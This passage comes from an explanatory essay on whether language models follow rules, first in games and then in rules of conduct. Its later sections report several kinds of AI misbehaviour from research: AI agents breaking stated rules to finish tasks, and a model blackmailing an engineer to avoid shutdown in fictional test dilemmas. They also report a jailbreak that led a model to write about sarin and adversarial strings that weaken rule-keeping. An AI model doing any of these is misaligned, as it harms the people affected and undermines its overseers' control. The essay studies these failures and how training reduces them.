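| Tic-tac-toe | no | 0 | 100% |
| Connect Four | no | 3 | 100% |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | yes | 0 | 100% |
| Backgammon | no | 200 | 99.9% |
| Generalised chess | yes | 189 | 100% |
| Hand of war | yes | 16 | 98% |
| Gin rummy | no | 199 | 75% |

Unfamiliar rules can't be the main reason for the forfeits, because Gemini forfeited every game of backgammon and none of generalised tic-tac-toe. The complexity of the moves probably mattered more. Some forfeits may have been caused by late or badly written answers rather than illegal moves.

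When the program is in use, it keeps the moves legal. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) divides the work in the same way, with the language model writing the code and the program running it. But unlike a filter written by a human programmer, this program is also evidence about the model. In generalised chess, Gemini wrote the rules into code without a detected error, so it can't have forfeited games in direct play simply because it couldn't understand the rules. It did have the advantage of being able to correct its mistakes when writing the program, which took about five attempts on average.

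A program also repeats any mistake in its code. The gin rummy program got the game's complicated scoring wrong, and the player that used it forfeited 94 per cent of its games against an opponent with the true rules. The program for Hand of war was 98 per cent accurate, but it still led to forfeits in 50 of 200 games against Gemini.

Tests may miss such mistakes if the rule rarely matters. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied a game with an added rule, under which games that reached a length limit were decided by the players' remaining material. The rule decided 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of games between competent players. A program without the rule could pass every test on a sample of random games, yet it won only 40.4 per cent of the time, compared with 49.5 per cent in an even contest.

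If a rule comes up in a share *r* of random games, the chance that *N* such games never show it is:

*(1 − r)^N*

With *r* at 2.5 per cent, a set of five games would miss the rule 88 per cent of the time, and a set of 100 about 8 per cent of the time. Aguilar Martín multiplies this chance by the harm the missing rule does in play to estimate the danger of relying on the tests.

Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family wrote the rule into code correctly when the instructions stated it, but when the instructions left it out, they failed to infer it, even from additional examples chosen to show it. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models were translating rules, not inferring them. The experiment covered only a few games and didn't include GPT-6, but it suggests that a complete rulebook can help more than a large number of examples.

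Enforcing the rules also does not make a model good at the game. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested two small language models on a new strategy game. About 98 per cent of their free-text answers were illegal or badly written. When software restricted them to legal moves, they played worse than a player that picked legal moves at random.

Translating rules into programs correctly is harder outside games. *DeonticBench* (2026) asked models to do this for legal and policy rules, and many of their programs ran but gave wrong answers.

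### From chess moves to safety instructions

Near the end of his essay, Marcus gives an example from AI safety. A Claude model's system prompt prohibited it from providing information that could be used to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, reported that a simple jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions) led it to write many pages about making the nerve gas sarin. Marcus attributes this to the same failure he sees in chess. He argues that Claude can't reliably enforce its instructions because it has no model of the world or of its own conversation.

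Claude broke the instruction in the example, but it may still have understood it. Researchers could test this by showing Claude the answer in a new conversation and asking whether the answer broke the instruction. If Claude said yes, the problem would be less like losing track of a chessboard and more like giving in to pressure.

Rules of conduct are also less exact than those of chess, which determine whether any move is legal. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) points out that workplace rules usually specify what to do but not when to stop. A policy might require staff to show empathy to an upset customer before they discuss a solution. It may not cover a customer who only wants to know the refund amount and gets angrier with each expression of sympathy. A model that follows the policy exactly would handle this customer badly.

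Even a rule that looks exact can be unclear. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), models had to classify notes but give a fixed answer if a note mentioned a code word such as "velvet". Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed such rules 85 to 96 per cent of the time, but they usually failed when the note contained a longer word such as "velvetwood". The researchers did not count this as a mention, though a person might reasonably have asked whether it was one.

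Incentives also differ. A model gains nothing from an illegal chess move, because the program running the game rejects it, but breaking a rule of conduct often makes a task easier to complete. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 models as agents on realistic work tasks, with a rule stated either by the user or in a document. The table shows how often the models broke the rule, on average, and what happened when the researchers made the agents more persistent.

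| Where the rule was | Ordinary agent | More persistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Persistence shouldn't change how a model understands a rule, so the increase suggests that some violations came from trying to finish the task. The large effect of the rule's location is harder to interpret, because an agent may not have read the document carefully or may have given it less authority than the user. The averages also obscure a sharp division between models. Without the added persistence, six models broke 50 to 66 per cent of the rules in documents, while the other six broke 0.5 to 6.2 per cent.

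Many questions of conduct also require judgement, because two rules conflict or the right answer depends on what someone intends to do. Developers have tried to set some firm limits, which they call hard constraints. *BMMS* (2026) tested models on those in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. GPT-4o broke them in 41.5 per cent of matched tests and a newer OpenAI model in 31.7 per cent. Two Claude models, which Anthropic had not trained to follow that document, broke them in 22.0 and 23.2 per cent. A model's compliance with a written rule therefore seems to depend on its training in general, not only on training with that document.

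As in chess, though, a good average doesn't show how a model will behave when someone is trying to make it break the rules. Balogh and Jelasity searched for legal moves that would draw an illegal reply. Mu and colleagues did something similar with written rules, using an automatic method to find strings of text that made models more likely to break a rule when added to a request. With these strings, one small model, Vicuna, kept to the prohibitions in 17.0 per cent of tests, down from 69.6 per cent.

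### Training on cases and training on reasons

A model trained to behave well, like one that learns a game from examples, may not apply a rule in cases unlike those in its training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could pursue its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted wrongly in 22 per cent of tests.

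The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas. This lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1 per cent.

But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce bad behaviour in a separate set of automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Similarly, Marosi and Antal's small chess model got better at answering knight checks after practising them, but no better at blocking checks from other pieces.

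Kutasov and colleagues improved the model more broadly by training it on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. These conversations looked quite different from the tests, where the AI itself had to act. With only 3 million tokens of advice, the model did as well on those tests as it had with about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and it did better on the audits.

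The improvement apparently needed both well-reasoned answers and cases unlike the test. Reasons alone can't explain the better audit results, because the test-like training sets in that comparison seem to have included reasons too. The advice format alone wasn't enough either. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave), the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent, almost as high as before training.

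The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the constitution doesn't mention the test dilemmas. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to behave better. The researchers had worried that a model might learn to recite it without acting on it. This result differs from the case of the queen and the knight, where being able to state the rules did not go together with following them.

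These experiments mainly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers don't fully understand why the methods work. They also say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations the tests didn't cover. No program can check a model's behaviour against the constitution the way a chess program can check a move against every rule of the game.
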